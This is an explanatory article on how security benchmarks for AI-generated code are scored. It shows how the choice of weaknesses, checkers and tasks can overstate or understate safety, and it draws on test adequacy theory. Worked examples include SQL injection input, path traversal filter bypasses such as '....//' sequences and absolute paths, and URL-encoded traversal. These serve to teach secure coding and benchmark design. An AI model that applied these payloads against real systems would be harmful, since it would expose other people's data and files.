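# How narrow vulnerability checks overstate the safety of AI-generated code

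## How a security score for AI-written code is produced

Language models write much of today's software, and since 2021 researchers have built benchmarks that rate how secure this code is. Such a benchmark is a fixed set of programming tasks with a procedure for judging the answers. Usually each task invites one kind of security flaw. The model writes a program, a tool or a person looks for that flaw, and the score is the share of programs in which the check did not find it. A program that passes may have other flaws, so the score is not the share of the model's code that is secure.

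### Weaknesses and vulnerabilities

Security specialists distinguish between weaknesses and vulnerabilities. A weakness is a type of flaw. MITRE's *New to CWE* defines it as a condition in software or hardware that could, under certain circumstances, contribute to the introduction of vulnerabilities. A vulnerability is a specific flaw in a particular program that an attacker can use. Similarly, one of the definitions listed by NIST, the US standards institute, describes a vulnerability as a weakness that someone can exploit or trigger to do harm.

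MITRE, a US non-profit organisation, maintains the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), the standard catalogue of weaknesses, which gives each type a number. CWE-798, for example, is a password or key written directly into the source code. OpenSSF's *Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE)* glossary entry explains that a publicly known flaw in a specific product gets a CVE identifier, which comes from a different catalogue.

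CWE-89 is SQL injection. SQL is the language in which programs send commands to databases, and the flaw arises when a program mixes a user's text into such a command. The Python function below, adapted from an example in MITRE's *CWE-89* entry, looks up a user's items by name:

```python
def find_items(db, owner, name):
    query = ("SELECT * FROM items WHERE owner = '" + owner
             + "' AND itemname = '" + name + "'")
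    return db.execute(query).fetchall()
```

With ordinary input the function works. But suppose a user called wiley enters `name' OR 'a'='a` as the item name. The first quotation mark closes the text early, and the database reads what follows as part of the command:

```sql
SELECT * FROM items WHERE owner = 'wiley' AND itemname = 'name' OR 'a'='a'
```

Since `'a'='a'` is true for every row, the database returns everybody's items. The usual repair is a parameterized query, which sends the command and the user's text separately:

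```python
def find_items(db, owner, name):
    query = "SELECT * FROM items WHERE owner = ? AND itemname = ?"
    return db.execute(query, (owner, name)).fetchall()
```

Now the database treats the whole odd string as the name of an item and finds nothing.

The second version is free of SQL injection, but its security also depends on the code around it. In MITRE's example, the owner's name comes from the login session. If a programmer took it from the web address instead, any visitor could read wiley's items by typing "wiley" there, and the program would still pass a check for SQL injection.

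The CWE catalogue had 956 weaknesses at its October 2026 release (MITRE, *News & Events*, 2026), too many for a benchmark to cover, so researchers often start from a shortlist. One common shortlist is the CWE Top 25, a yearly ranking based on recently reported vulnerabilities. MITRE (2025) started from 39,080 records for the 2025 edition. MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* (2025) ranks cross-site scripting first and SQL injection second. In cross-site scripting, an attacker gets their own script into a web page that other people view. The other common shortlist is the OWASP Top 10, from the non-profit Open Worldwide Application Security Project. It lists ten broad categories of risk in web applications, such as injection and broken access control, and most of them cover many CWE entries.

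Using the catalogue as a yardstick is consistent with its original goals. According to MITRE's *Twenty Years of Community-Developed Cybersecurity Weakness Knowledge*, CWE went public in 2006, and those goals included a baseline for evaluating security tools.

### One score from start to finish

In June 2021 GitHub released Copilot, an assistant that completes code as a programmer types. Two months later, *Asleep at the Keyboard?* (Pearce, Ahmad and colleagues, 2021) presented the first systematic study of how secure Copilot's suggestions were. Many later benchmarks use the same basic method, and one of the study's tasks is enough to show how it produces a score.

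The weakness for this task was SQL injection, then sixth in the Top 25. Choosing which weaknesses to test is the first step that loses information, because nobody will look for the ones left out. Pearce and colleagues omitted seven of the 2021 Top 25, including missing authorization, where the program never checks whether a user is allowed to do what they request. Their reasons were mostly practical: the analysis tool could not detect the weakness, the evidence lay outside the single source file, or the fault was more in the system's design than in any line of code.

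The task was an unfinished Python web application in which Copilot had to write an "unsubscribe" function that removes an email address, supplied in the user's request, from a database. A function that pastes the address directly into the SQL command removes it just as a careful one does, but it allows SQL injection. A short exercise like this leaves out context, which matters a lot. In a separate experiment, the researchers shortened the task and varied the surrounding text. In the plain version, 6 of 25 completions allowed SQL injection. When the file also contained a safely written database function, none of 18 did, and when that function was unsafe instead, 17 of 18 did. The model was the same throughout, so the pass rate depends on both the model and the prompt.

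The researchers then asked Copilot for 25 completions of the original task and kept 12, after removing duplicates and programs that would not compile. The score doesn't count the other 13 as either secure or vulnerable.

The checker, which decides whether a program is insecure, was GitHub's code-searching tool CodeQL. Its standard suite for Python covers 153 properties, but Pearce and colleagues ran a targeted check, set to report only the weakness that each task was designed to provoke. They acknowledged that this left out other weaknesses, which many of the generated files had. A poorly written login function, for example, might both allow SQL injection and protect passwords badly, but only the first would count against it in an SQL injection task. They also gave Copilot the benefit of the doubt by marking a completion as non-vulnerable if it built an unsafe SQL command but broke off before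 sending it to the database. They did not test whether the code did what the prompt asked, so a function that updated a record when it should have deleted one could pass.

CodeQL flagged 8 of the 12 programs and passed the other four, so the pass rate for this task is one third. Copilot's top-ranked suggestion was among the four that passed, so someone who counted only top suggestions would record a pass for the same task. This is the last step where information is lost, because a single percentage doesn't show which suggestions were counted.

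The whole study had 89 such tasks and 1,689 programs, of which about 40% were vulnerable by its standard. It consisted of three experiments:

| Experiment | Tasks | Programs | Vulnerable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 weaknesses from the Top 25, in C and Python | 54 | 1,084 | 44% |
| Variations on one SQL injection prompt | 17 | 407 | 37% |
| Hardware weaknesses, in the circuit language Verilog | 18 | 198 | 28% |

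Pearce and colleagues called a program "vulnerable", a slightly strong word, if it definitively showed the characteristics of the weakness under test. They did not ask whether an attacker could exploit it. Because they built every task around an opportunity to go wrong, the 40% doesn't estimate how often Copilot wrote insecure code in everyday use. It probably overstates that rate, since plenty of ordinary code never touches a database or a password. For the programs tested, though, the figure understates how many had a security flaw of any kind. That share can't be lower than the share with the one flaw under test, leaving aside false alarms, which the researchers thought possible in some edge cases.

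### Who or what decides

CodeQL could not assess every task in this study, so the researchers checked some of the Python and C tasks and all of the Verilog tasks by hand. Later benchmarks have used four kinds of checker.

- A static analyser, such as CodeQL, Semgrep or Bandit, searches source code for known insecure patterns without running it. It can get through thousands of programs cheaply, but it misses flaws that no rule describes and flags some code that is safe.
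- An attack test runs the program on a hostile input and observes whether something forbidden happens, such as a stranger's data coming back. A failure is strong evidence of a real flaw, while a pass covers only the inputs that somebody thought to try.
- A human reviewer reads the code and can take account of its purpose, for instance which uploaded files would be dangerous on this particular site. Reviewing is slow, and two competent people may disagree.
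- A language model can also read the code and give a verdict, at a scale no team of reviewers could match. Its mistakes are hard to predict, and it may share blind spots with the model that wrote the program.

The choice of checker can change a security score by more than the differences the benchmark is supposed to measure. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison by the creators of SecurityEval, an early security benchmark for AI-written code. On code from Copilot, CodeQL found the targeted weakness in 18% of samples, while manual inspection found it in 74%. The same code would therefore have had a pass rate of 82% with CodeQL and 26% with manual inspection.

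### Code that works but is insecure

Pearce and colleagues left out correctness on purpose, because they were asking how often insecure code appears. This is an obvious flaw if the score is used to rank models, because a program that does nothing or crashes on its first line has no SQL injection. Peng, Cui and colleagues (2025) use the do-nothing program as an extreme case when criticizing earlier benchmarks in *CWEVAL*. They also point out that people notice broken code and throw it away. Working code with a vulnerability is more dangerous, since a programmer without security training has little reason to reject it.

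CWEval tests whether code works and whether it is secure. Every task involves an operation with security consequences, such as redirecting a visitor to a web address that a user supplied. The task description must be clear enough for a model to get the function right, but it must not hint at security, because the typical user won't think to ask. Each task has at least two reference solutions. One passes the functional tests but fails a security test, which shows that working code for the task can still be insecure. The other passes every test, which shows that the task can be done securely without giving up the function. CWEval is much more careful than the early benchmarks, but its security tests still look only for the weakness that each task was built around.

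Two scores are in use. The security pass rate is the share of programs in which the checker found no vulnerabilities, whether or not the programs work. The joint pass rate is the share that pass both the functional tests and the security check.

Santos de Moura and colleagues ran 32 models on CWEval's 119 tasks, which cover 31 weaknesses in five programming languages. They collected 100 answers per task from each model. Among the newest flagship models of seven families, the share of answers that worked but failed the security test ranged from 13% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 28% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The Google model's answers worked 94% of the time, so about 66% of all its answers both worked and passed the security test. In every family, the newest models wrote more code that met both conditions than the oldest did. A footnote in the paper defines "secure" code as code that passed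 a set of targeted security tests.

### From single functions to whole applications

Early successors to the work of Pearce and colleagues, such as SecurityEval and Meta's CyberSecEval, kept to short pieces of code and static detection. CWEval replaced static analysis with attack tests but still has models write one function at a time. BaxBench, as Santos de Moura and colleagues describe it, moved to complete backend applications, which run on the server side of a web service. Its attacks succeed against around half of the applications that pass the functional tests. SEC-bench tests agents, which are models that work through many steps with software tools. Its tasks come from real vulnerability reports, and the agents have to exploit or repair the flaw.

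Many of the security rules in a whole application are specific to it. In *Specification-Driven Development Benchmark*, Grynets, Kaskun and colleagues (2026) had an agent build the backend of a tennis court booking service. A specification for such a service may allow users to cancel bookings without stating whose, or give managers special powers without limiting them to the courts they manage. The researchers ran each version of the service through 221 tests that the agent had not seen. There were 50 failures without explicit security requirements, 42 with a general security standard from OWASP, and 36 with a security model written for this application, which helped most in areas such as business rules and the protection of administrator accounts.

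## Which weaknesses are on the list, and which are not

Veracode, which sells tools for finding flaws in software, tests AI-written code for only four weaknesses in its *GenAI Code Security Report* (2026). It publishes a pass rate for each, so anyone can recalculate the security score with a different list and see how much it depends on the choice of weaknesses.

### Four weaknesses and one average

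The four weaknesses on the list are SQL injection, cross-site scripting, weak cryptography and log injection. Weak cryptography means protecting data with an algorithm that attackers know how to break. Log injection happens when a program copies a user's text into its log file without removing line breaks. A visitor who enters a username, a line break and then "admin logged in" leaves an extra line in the log that looks genuine.

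Each task is one function in Java, JavaScript, C# or Python. Veracode replaced part of the body with a comment describing the missing step. The model receives the function and an instruction to fill the gap, with no mention of security. There are five tasks for each pair of weakness and language, 80 in total. Veracode runs its own static analyser on every answer that compiles. It doesn't test whether the code does its job, so the pass rate measures only security. A manual check of a small sample suggested that safe but useless code was extremely rare.

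In summer 2026 the pass rates were 87% for cryptography, 83% for SQL injection, 15% for cross-site scripting and 12% for log injection. The plain average of these is 49%. With the same models and analyser, the average would be 85% if the list included only cryptography and SQL injection, and 14% if it included only cross-site scripting and log injection. By comparison, the best and worst of the eleven models that Veracode ranked that summer were 18 points apart, at 68% and 50%.

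Small changes to the list also affect the score. If *x* is the share of tasks from the two easier classes, these rates give a score of about 14 + 71*x* percent. In a set of 80 tasks, replacing seven from the harder classes with seven from the easier ones would therefore add about six points.

The gain in the latest edition was also six points. On 29 October, Veracode (2026) announced that the average had risen to 62%, from 56% in the summer, and called this the first meaningful gain since 2025. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6-Sol shared the top score of 73%. The company gave the previous high as 68%, although its summer report lists a score of 72% for GPT-5 Mini a year earlier.

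The blogger Vonk (2026) went through the October results in *AI-written code is getting safer, mostly where it was easy* and noticed that the rates for the four classes had hardly changed. The table adds figures from Veracode's *Spring 2026 GenAI Code Security Update* (2026), which used the same 80-task design.

| Pass rate | Spring 2026 | Summer 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak cryptography | 86% | 87% | 87% |
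| SQL injection | 82% | 83% | 84% |
| Cross-site scripting | 15% | 15% | 18% |
| Log injection | 13% | 12% | 13% |
| Published average | 55% | 56% | 62% |

A three-point rise in one class out of four adds less than one point to the average, so it can't explain a six-point rise. Vonk also found that the October class rates average 50.4%, while the scores of the 18 ranked models average 62.1%. He could find no explanation for the difference. He added that the summer ranking had only eleven models, so some of the gain may come from comparing different sets of models.

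The summer report has the same gap. Its eleven ranked models average 56%, but Veracode puts general-purpose models at 52% and coding models at 51%, which cannot average to 56% in any proportion. The breakdowns almost certainly cover a wider set of models, probably all those tested since the series began, which by then numbered over a hundred. If so, the newest models will barely affect the rates for each weakness class, and the small rise for cross-site scripting could reflect a much larger change among recent models. Without class rates for the newest models alone, readers cannot tell which weaknesses the gain came from.

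Veracode attributes the large differences between the classes to whether the remedy depends on context. SQL injection and weak cryptography have remedies that work everywhere. For example, a parameterized query is the safer choice whatever the data, so a model can learn to use one by default. For cross-site scripting and log injection, the right choice depends on whether a variable holds text from a user, which a model often can't determine from a single function. Veracode calls this an architectural limitation of the models.

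That seems too strong. The tasks leave out the rest of the application, and Veracode tried to limit the number of tasks in which a variable's name reveals the answer. A model could still pass by cleaning every variable before it reaches a page or a log, which would be sensible. But a model that doesn't do this in an isolated function might do better when given the whole application.

### How checkers shape the list

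Veracode wanted weaknesses in the OWASP Top 10 that its analyser detects very accurately, so that nobody would have to review the results by hand. This is sensible, since analysers make mistakes, but it means that the weaknesses the score covers depend partly on what the tool can detect. Pearce and colleagues left some weaknesses out for the same reason. When the developers of StarCoder, an open model for writing code, reused that study's 54 tasks in C and Python in 2023, they kept only the 40 that had an automated test.

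Such cuts do not necessarily raise the models' scores. Log injection is on Veracode's list because the analyser handles it well, and models do worst on that class. Low scores are not bad for Veracode's business either. Vonk points out that the company's October post recommends a mid-tier model combined with Veracode's own scanner over a top model without a scanner.

Another of Veracode's criteria probably matters more. The company wanted tasks where a plain description of the function allows both a secure and an insecure version. It therefore excluded path manipulation, in which a user's input makes the program access a file it shouldn't. A model can write a general check on file paths, but it can't know which paths are legitimate in a particular application. The same reasoning would exclude most tasks that depend on who may see, change or delete what. Someone reading only the average wouldn't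 learn that these were missing.

### What nine benchmarks cover

In *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (October 2026), Wu, Ge and colleagues compared nine benchmarks, including their own, LSCBench. They counted how many of the 2025 CWE Top 25 and how many of MITRE's Top 10 KEV Weaknesses each one includes. KEV stands for "known exploited vulnerabilities", meaning flaws that attackers have used in practice. Of the benchmarks not mentioned earlier, SALLM and SecCodePLT consist of short Python tasks, while A.S.E, SecureAgentBench and SusVibes have the model work inside an existing project.

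| Benchmark | Tasks | Languages | Of the Top 25 | Of the KEV 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSCBench | 450 | 7 | 21 | 8 |
| SusVibes | 186 | 1 | 16 | 6 |
| Pearce and colleagues (without Verilog) | 71 | 2 | 13 | 7 |
| SecCodePLT | 1,345 | 1 | 13 | 5 |
| SALLM | 100 | 1 | 11 | 6 |
| CWEval | 119 | 5 | 10 | 5 |
| BaxBench | 392 | 6 | 9 | 4 |
| SecureAgentBench | 105 | 2 | 7 | 3 |
| A.S.E | 120 | 5 | 4 | 3 |

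The number of tasks is a poor guide to breadth. SecCodePLT has 1,345 tasks and covers 13 of the Top 25, as many as Pearce and colleagues covered with 71. A.S.E has no tasks on 21 of the 25, so a model could get a perfect score without being tested on them. Coverage also goes out of date. Pearce and colleagues chose 18 weaknesses from the 2021 Top 25, and by this count those 18 include only 13 of the 2025 Top 25.

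A weakness outside the Top 25 can still be important. About two thirds of the 31 weaknesses CWEval tests are outside the ranking. Two of the four Veracode tests, log injection and weak cryptography, are also absent from the 2025 edition.

These counts come from the makers of the benchmark that scores highest on them, and they show only whether a weakness appears in a benchmark, not how often. LSCBench counts as covering missing authorization, which MITRE ranks fourth, because it includes one such vulnerability. It has 18 for path traversal, in which an attacker uses a file name to reach files outside the intended folder.

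### Local checks and unstated policies

Wu and colleagues built LSCBench from 150 real vulnerabilities. Of these, 115 have public CVE records, and security experts recreated the other 35 from flaws in their own companies' Java code. Each vulnerability becomes three tasks of different sizes:

- In a function task, the agent fills in the missing functions inside an existing project, on average 155 lines.
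- In a file task, it writes the affected files from scratch, on average 1,782 lines.
- In a repository task, it rebuilds a larger part of the project, on average 4,120 lines.

The specification describes what the software should do and leaves out security. The agent can build and run the project, but it never sees the functional and attack tests that decide the result. The researchers wrote these tests from scratch with help from an AI agent, and each attack test had to fail on the vulnerable original and pass on the repaired version.

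The researchers tested six agents: Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GLM-5.3, Qwen3.8-Max, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi-K3. Depending on the agent, 74% to 91% of answers worked. The joint pass rate ranged from 16% for Kimi-K3 to 25% for Claude Fable 5. Several of the researchers belong to Alibaba's Qwen team, whose model helped write the tests and specifications but came third.

Pooling the six agents gives these results for each family of weaknesses:

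| Family | Vulnerabilities | Worked | Worked and passed the attack tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory safety | 24 | 77.5% | 34.3% |
| Paths and files | 24 | 89.4% | 24.3% |
| Injection | 40 | 86.4% | 23.9% |
| Deserialization | 7 | 96.8% | 19.0% |
| Access control | 24 | 91.7% | 18.3% |
| Input validation and limits | 16 | 85.4% | 14.6% |
| Server-side request forgery | 7 | 89.7% | 2.4% |
| Information exposure | 8 | 88.2% | 0.7% |

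Memory safety means staying within the memory a program has set aside. Deserialization turns stored data back into live objects, which is dangerous if an attacker supplied the data. In server-side request forgery, an attacker gets a server to fetch something they couldn't reach themselves. Information exposure means revealing data the program should have withheld.

The two lowest rates are for server-side request forgery, with three successes in 126 attempts, and information exposure, with one in 144. A benchmark with only those two families would have a joint pass rate of about 1.5%, and one with only memory safety would have 34%. The overall rate, about 21% across the six agents, also depends on how many vulnerabilities each family contributes. Giving all eight families equal weight would lower it to 17%.

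Wu and colleagues explain the order by distinguishing local checks from unstated policies. A local check is a precaution within the code the agent is writing that a careful programmer would include without thinking about attackers. One task comes from libheif, a library for reading image files. Some images consist of references to other images, and the code has to follow these references in a loop. In the vulnerable version, the program read outside its memory when the list of references was empty. Five of the six agents wrote a loop that handled an empty list. Qwen3.8-Max, whose work the researchers followed step by step, wrote the loop correctly without ever discussing the malicious case.

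An unstated policy is a rule about what the application should allow that appears in neither the specification nor the surrounding code. For example, LocalAI, a program for running AI models, can install a model from an address the user supplies. If the address points to a file on the server's own disk, LocalAI reads that file. The official fix checks that the file is inside the models folder, but none of the six agents added this check. GPT-5.6 Sol's version passed all 12 functional tests but failed all 11 attack tests, exposing the server's list of user accounts, among other things. Its code located each file correctly, but nothing in the task specified which files a stranger may read.

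The distinction fits the top and bottom of the table well, but the middle less well. OS command injection, where user input becomes part of a command to the operating system, can be fixed locally by passing the arguments as a list, so that no command interpreter reads them. Agents' code worked and resisted this attack in 35% of attempts. Code injection belongs to the same family, but its rate was 5%, lower than the rate for access control, which is mostly about policy. The rate for missing authentication, another policy question, was 33%, though this covers only two vulnerabilities.

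Some of these failures reflect missing information as well as poor judgement. An agent should not need to be told to stop strangers from reading arbitrary files on a server, since no sensible specification would allow it. But the application's owner decides which fields of a customer record a web page may show, and a good engineer would ask. The agents couldn't, because Wu and colleagues switched off their interactive tools. Stating the policy only partly solves the problem. In the tennis court study by Grynets, Kaskun and colleagues, most of the failures remained even with a security model written for the application.

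The security company Tenzai reported an even sharper split. The coding agents it tested avoided injection flaws but failed on authorization, the rules about who may do what. A benchmark limited to injection would have made those agents look safe. This is the clearest way a narrow list overstates security. It is also likely to happen, because policy weaknesses such as these are the hardest to put into a short task and for an analyser to recognise.

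### The same weakness in different benchmarks

So far "SQL injection" has stood for an easy class and "cross-site scripting" for a hard one. LSCBench has them the other way round:

| | Veracode, summer 2026 | LSCBench |
|---|---|---|
| SQL injection | 83% | 19% |
| Cross-site scripting | 15% | 32% |

The measures differ because LSCBench counts an answer as passing only if it both works and resists the attack. But this can't explain the reversal, because even among the LSCBench answers that worked, fewer resisted SQL injection (24%) than cross-site scripting (35%).

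The difference in tasks is a better explanation. In Veracode's SQL injection tasks, the model writes a short query in isolation, and the standard fix is usually available. Wu and colleagues started from SQL injection flaws in real projects, which are probably less obvious than textbook ones. For cross-site scripting, the agents could search the project to see where the text came from, which Veracode's models could not do. LSCBench has only eight SQL injection vulnerabilities and six for cross-site scripting, so the exact figures deserve little weight. Still, the same weakness can be harder in one task than in another, so two benchmarks that list the same weaknesses could give very different scores.

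Another comparison gives a rough idea of how large such differences can be. *AI coding models make working code, not secure code* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports on a study in which Ilya Kabanov ran four models on 200 tasks from two established security benchmarks. Checkmarx, which sells application security, paid for the study but said it did not design the tests or influence the conclusions. Depending on the model, 83% to 95% of answers worked, but only 24% to 36% both worked and avoided the flaw the task tested for. All four models were also in Veracode's summer ranking, where no model scored below 50% and GPT-5.5 scored highest, at 68%.

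Some of that drop comes from requiring the code to work. But at most 17% of any model's answers didn't work, so even if all of those had been secure, GPT-5.5's security pass rate in Kabanov's study would be at most 36 + 17 = 53%. At least 15 points of the difference must come from the choice of weaknesses, the tasks or the checker.

Log injection is an exception to this variety. Santos de Moura and colleagues found that it remained a problem for most of their 32 models. They used CWEval's attack tests rather than a static analyser, so Veracode's tool is unlikely to explain the low pass rate.

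### Weaknesses that persist or return

Behind the overall improvement that Santos de Moura and colleagues found in every family of models, individual weaknesses went in different directions.

Like log injection, HTTP response splitting remained a weakness in the code from most models. In this attack, someone inserts line breaks into a header, one of the lines of information that a server sends before a web page, and so takes control of the rest of the response. Both weaknesses occur when a program lets a user's line breaks through to a place where a new line has a meaning. Neither is hard to fix once someone has thought of it, so the models seem more likely to be leaving out the fix by default than to be incapable of writing it.

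The newest proprietary models, from Google and OpenAI, did worse on some other weaknesses that their predecessors already handled. These were memory and integer weaknesses, such as reading beyond the end of a block of memory or letting a number grow too large for the space reserved for it.

Such a loss can easily go unnoticed in an overall score. CWEval has fewer than four tasks per weakness on average, so a model that went from always passing to always failing on a typical weakness would lose only about three points overall, and modest gains elsewhere would offset that. Santos de Moura and colleagues therefore want vendors to compare each new version with the last one weakness by weakness, and they advise developers to repeat their own security checks whenever they change models.

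Studies also rank programming languages differently. Most of the 32 models had the highest rate of vulnerabilities in C code. In LSCBench, C had the highest joint pass rate of any language, 30%, while PHP had the lowest, 10%. Wu and colleagues attribute much of the difference between languages to the weaknesses tested, since nearly all of their C tasks concern memory safety, the family their agents handled best. That leaves open why memory errors are a relative strength in one benchmark and a source of regressions in another. Veracode tested the same four weaknesses in equal numbers in every language, so the mix of weaknesses can't explain why Java's pass rate was 30%, against 57% to 63% for the others.

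### Hard lists and realistic lists

A short list of familiar weaknesses can make a model look safer than it is, and a list of hard ones can make it look worse than it is in ordinary use. LSCBench is an example, because Wu and colleagues deliberately chose difficult cases. They gave each publicly recorded vulnerability a score:

D = (F + L + R) / 3

F is the vulnerability's percentile rank for the number of files its repair changes, L for the number of lines the repair changes, and R for the size of the project. A vulnerability at the 90th percentile for files, the 80th for lines and the 70th for project size gets a score of 80. The researchers then selected the highest-scoring cases in each language while making sure to include every class of weakness. This selection makes the test demanding, so the best agent's result of 25% is not an estimate of how often it writes secure code in ordinary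 use.

Such an estimate would need to combine how often the opportunity for each weakness arises with how often the model then gets it wrong. Benchmarks measure only the error rate. In a hypothetical project with 1,000 functions, 100 might write a user's text to a log and 20 others might build a database query. At Veracode's summer rates, a model would produce about 88 log injections and three or four SQL injections. About 91% of the functions would be free of both flaws, far above the 49% average for the four classes. The owner might reasonably worry more about the few SQL injections than about all the log injections.

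A model's opportunities to introduce a weakness also depend on the tools around it. As Vonk notes, modern web frameworks neutralise users' text by default before putting it on a page. In a project that uses one, a model has to bypass this default to cause cross-site scripting, so a pass rate of 15% on isolated functions exaggerates the danger there.

One remedy is to choose weaknesses by how often they occur in real software and whether attackers use them, as the Top 25 and the KEV list do. The selection then no longer depends on what an analyser can detect or what fits into a short exercise. Choosing weaknesses this way doesn't reliably raise or lower the score. Log injection and weak cryptography, for example, are both absent from the 2025 Top 25. Dropping log injection from Veracode's summer figures would raise the class average from 49% to 62%, but dropping weak cryptography as well would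 bring it back to 49%.

These lists can also miss important weaknesses. They describe flaws reported in existing software, much of it written by people, and language models may make different mistakes. A weakness that few researchers look for will rank low however common it is. Including a weakness on the list also doesn't determine how much it should count toward the score, as LSCBench's single case of missing authorization shows.

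No fixed weighting will suit every project. A team that writes image-processing code in C has little use for a score based mostly on web applications. If a benchmark's makers publish the pass rate and number of tasks for each weakness, as Wu and colleagues do, each team can calculate a weighted average for the kind of software it writes.

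## What test adequacy theory says about a passed test

A program can pass a test for path traversal and still allow it, even when the list of weaknesses tested is the right one, because the test includes only a few of the hostile inputs an attacker could try. Since the 1970s, software researchers have studied test adequacy, the problem of when a set of tests is good enough that passing it is meaningful evidence that a program is correct. They were mostly concerned with ordinary bugs, but their results also apply to security if we count any input that makes the program do something forbidden as a failure.

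The made-up function below sends users the files they request and should never read anything outside one folder. It deletes `../` from file names because that sequence means "go up one folder".

```python
import os
FOLDER = "/srv/app/files"

def download(name):
    name = name.replace("../", "")
    with open(os.path.join(FOLDER, name), "rb") as f:
        return f.read()
```

The standard attack on such a function is to request `../../../etc/passwd`, which goes up three folders and then down to the file where Linux lists its user accounts.

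| Requested name | Name after the filter | File the function tries to open |
|---|---|---|
| `report.pdf` | `report.pdf` | `/srv/app/files/report.pdf` |
| `../../../etc/passwd` | `etc/passwd` | `/srv/app/files/etc/passwd`, which doesn't exist |
| `....//....//....//etc/passwd` | `../../../etc/passwd` | `/etc/passwd` |
| `/etc/passwd` | `/etc/passwd` | `/etc/passwd` |

The filter stops the standard attack, so a benchmark that used only this attack would count the function as secure. But deleting `../` from the middle of `....//` leaves another `../` behind. A full path such as `/etc/passwd` contains no `../` to delete, and `os.path.join` ignores the folder when given a full path. An attacker can use either method to read the account list.

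### Reliable and valid criteria

In 1972 the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra wrote that testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence. In *Toward a Theory of Test Data Selection* (1975), Goodenough and Gerhart proved that under certain conditions tests can show the absence of errors.

Their conditions concern the criterion, the rule that determines which sets of inputs count as a proper test. *A Contribution to the Theory of Program Testing* (Bougé, 1985) restates the definitions in logical notation. OK(*d*) means that a given program behaves properly on the input *d*. A test is a set of inputs, and it succeeds if the program behaves properly on all of them.

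- A criterion is reliable if all the tests that satisfy it agree. For any two such tests T₁ and T₂, T₁ succeeds exactly when T₂ does.
- A criterion is valid if it leaves room for finding a failure. Whenever OK(*d*) is false for some input *d*, at least one test that satisfies the criterion fails.

If a criterion is both reliable and valid, a single successful test that satisfies it proves the program correct. Suppose the program misbehaved on some input. Because the criterion is valid, some test satisfying it would fail. Because it is also reliable, every other such test would fail too, including the one that succeeded, which is a contradiction.

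One possible criterion for testing the download function is "include at least one name that tries to leave the folder". It is valid, because a test containing `/etc/passwd` satisfies it and fails. It isn't reliable, because a test containing only the standard attack also satisfies it and succeeds. The criterion "use exactly the standard attack" is reliable, because only one test satisfies it, but it isn't valid, because that test misses the flaw.

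The survey *Software Unit Test Coverage and Adequacy* (Zhu, Hall and May, 1997) mentions a result by Weyuker and Ostrand that every test criterion is either reliable or valid for any given program. If all the tests that satisfy a criterion have the same outcome, the criterion is reliable. If their outcomes differ, at least one test has found a failure, so the criterion is valid.

Benchmarks with attack tests usually run the same attacks on every answer to a task. A fixed set like this is automatically reliable, so it is ideal if it is also valid, meaning that the attacks catch every program that has the flaw. That requires a recall of 100%, and whether the attacks achieve it is what a user of the benchmark wants to know. Bougé accordingly splits the work into proving that the criterion is ideal and running the tests, but a benchmark normally only runs the tests.

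An ideal test would prove only that OK(*d*) holds for every input *d*. A targeted check defines OK(*d*) as the absence of one weakness, so passing even an ideal test of this kind would not rule out other weaknesses.

Goodenough and Gerhart also showed by example that running every statement or every path in a program is not usually enough to make a test reliable. The download function has no branches, so an ordinary request for `report.pdf` runs every line and the only path, and a coverage tool would report 100%.

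### No general recipe

According to Zhu and colleagues, William Howden showed in 1976 that no algorithm can take an arbitrary program with unlimited possible inputs and produce a finite set of tests whose success proves the program correct.

No procedure can produce a decisive finite test for every program. For any program M, we can write a function that accepts a number *n* and runs M for *n* steps. The function returns a stored password if M has finished by then, and nothing otherwise. It therefore leaks the password on some input if and only if M eventually finishes. A procedure that always produced a decisive finite test could determine whether any given M ever finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do this.

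Howden's result rules out a method that works for all programs, but it doesn't rule out proving a particular program secure or finding decisive tests for a restricted group of programs. Chow's *Testing Software Design Modeled by Finite-State Machines*, for instance, considers only the control structure of software, and only where a machine with a fixed number of states can represent it. *Finiteness and Bounds of Complete Test Point Sets for Program Verification* (1976), a Virginia Tech technical report, concerns the equivalence of two programs. If both belong to a known finite set of programs, a finite number of inputs is enough to establish that they are equivalent, and the expected number is at most the logarithm of the set's size.

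These restrictions are hard to apply to a language model, which may answer the same task in ways that no benchmark author has foreseen. The alternative is to state an assumption about the answers. Bernot (1992), in *A Theory of Test Selection from Formal Specifications*, calls such assumptions hypotheses and writes that they "express the gap between the success of the test and the correctness". For the standard path traversal attack, the hypothesis is that a function that blocks this request also blocks every other way out of the folder. Writing this hypothesis down makes it clear that it is doubtful and would let a benchmark's readers judge it.

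### From tested functions to an application

No finite test is decisive in general, but in "Axiomatizing Software Test Data Adequacy" (1986), Elaine Weyuker proposed eleven axioms that any sensible notion of test adequacy should satisfy. Four of them apply directly to tests of single functions, which most security benchmarks use, and to what happens when a programmer combines those functions into an application.

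Monotonicity means that an adequate set of tests stays adequate when someone adds more. If a benchmark's attacks on a function are adequate, a team can therefore add attacks that suit its own application, and the larger set will also be adequate. Monotonicity also means that if a large set of attacks is inadequate for some program, so is any selection from it. The original form of mutation adequacy, which judges tests by whether they detect small deliberate faults, violated this seemingly obvious axiom.

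Antiextensionality means that two programs can behave identically on every input and still need different tests. Suppose one download function works out the full path of the requested file and refuses anything outside the folder, while another blocks ten suspicious patterns. Even if both are secure, the second needs more tests, because each pattern could contain a mistake. Benchmark developers write the attacks before they see the answers. Wu and colleagues first tried their attacks on a vulnerable and a repaired version, which is a useful precaution, but an agent's answer may be built differently from both and need attacks that developers would not think of from either version.

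Antidecomposition means that tests can be adequate for a whole program but inadequate for its parts, so even if an application passes, code copied out of it may not be safe. For example, a web form might accept only digits and pass them to a database function. No test through the form can send the function a quotation mark, so testing would miss an SQL injection flaw that appears when a programmer reuses the function behind a search box.

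Anticomposition is the reverse. Adequate tests of every part do not necessarily add up to an adequate test of the whole, which matters most for function-level benchmarks. Suppose one function correctly rejects file names that contain `..`, and another correctly decodes web encodings, in which `%2e` stands for a full stop and `%2f` for a slash. If the application checks the name before decoding it, a request for `%2e%2e%2fsecrets.txt` passes the check and then becomes `../secrets.txt`. The fault is in the order of the calls, so neither function's tests could have found it. The same goes for the database lookup that relies on its caller to supply the owner's name from the login session.

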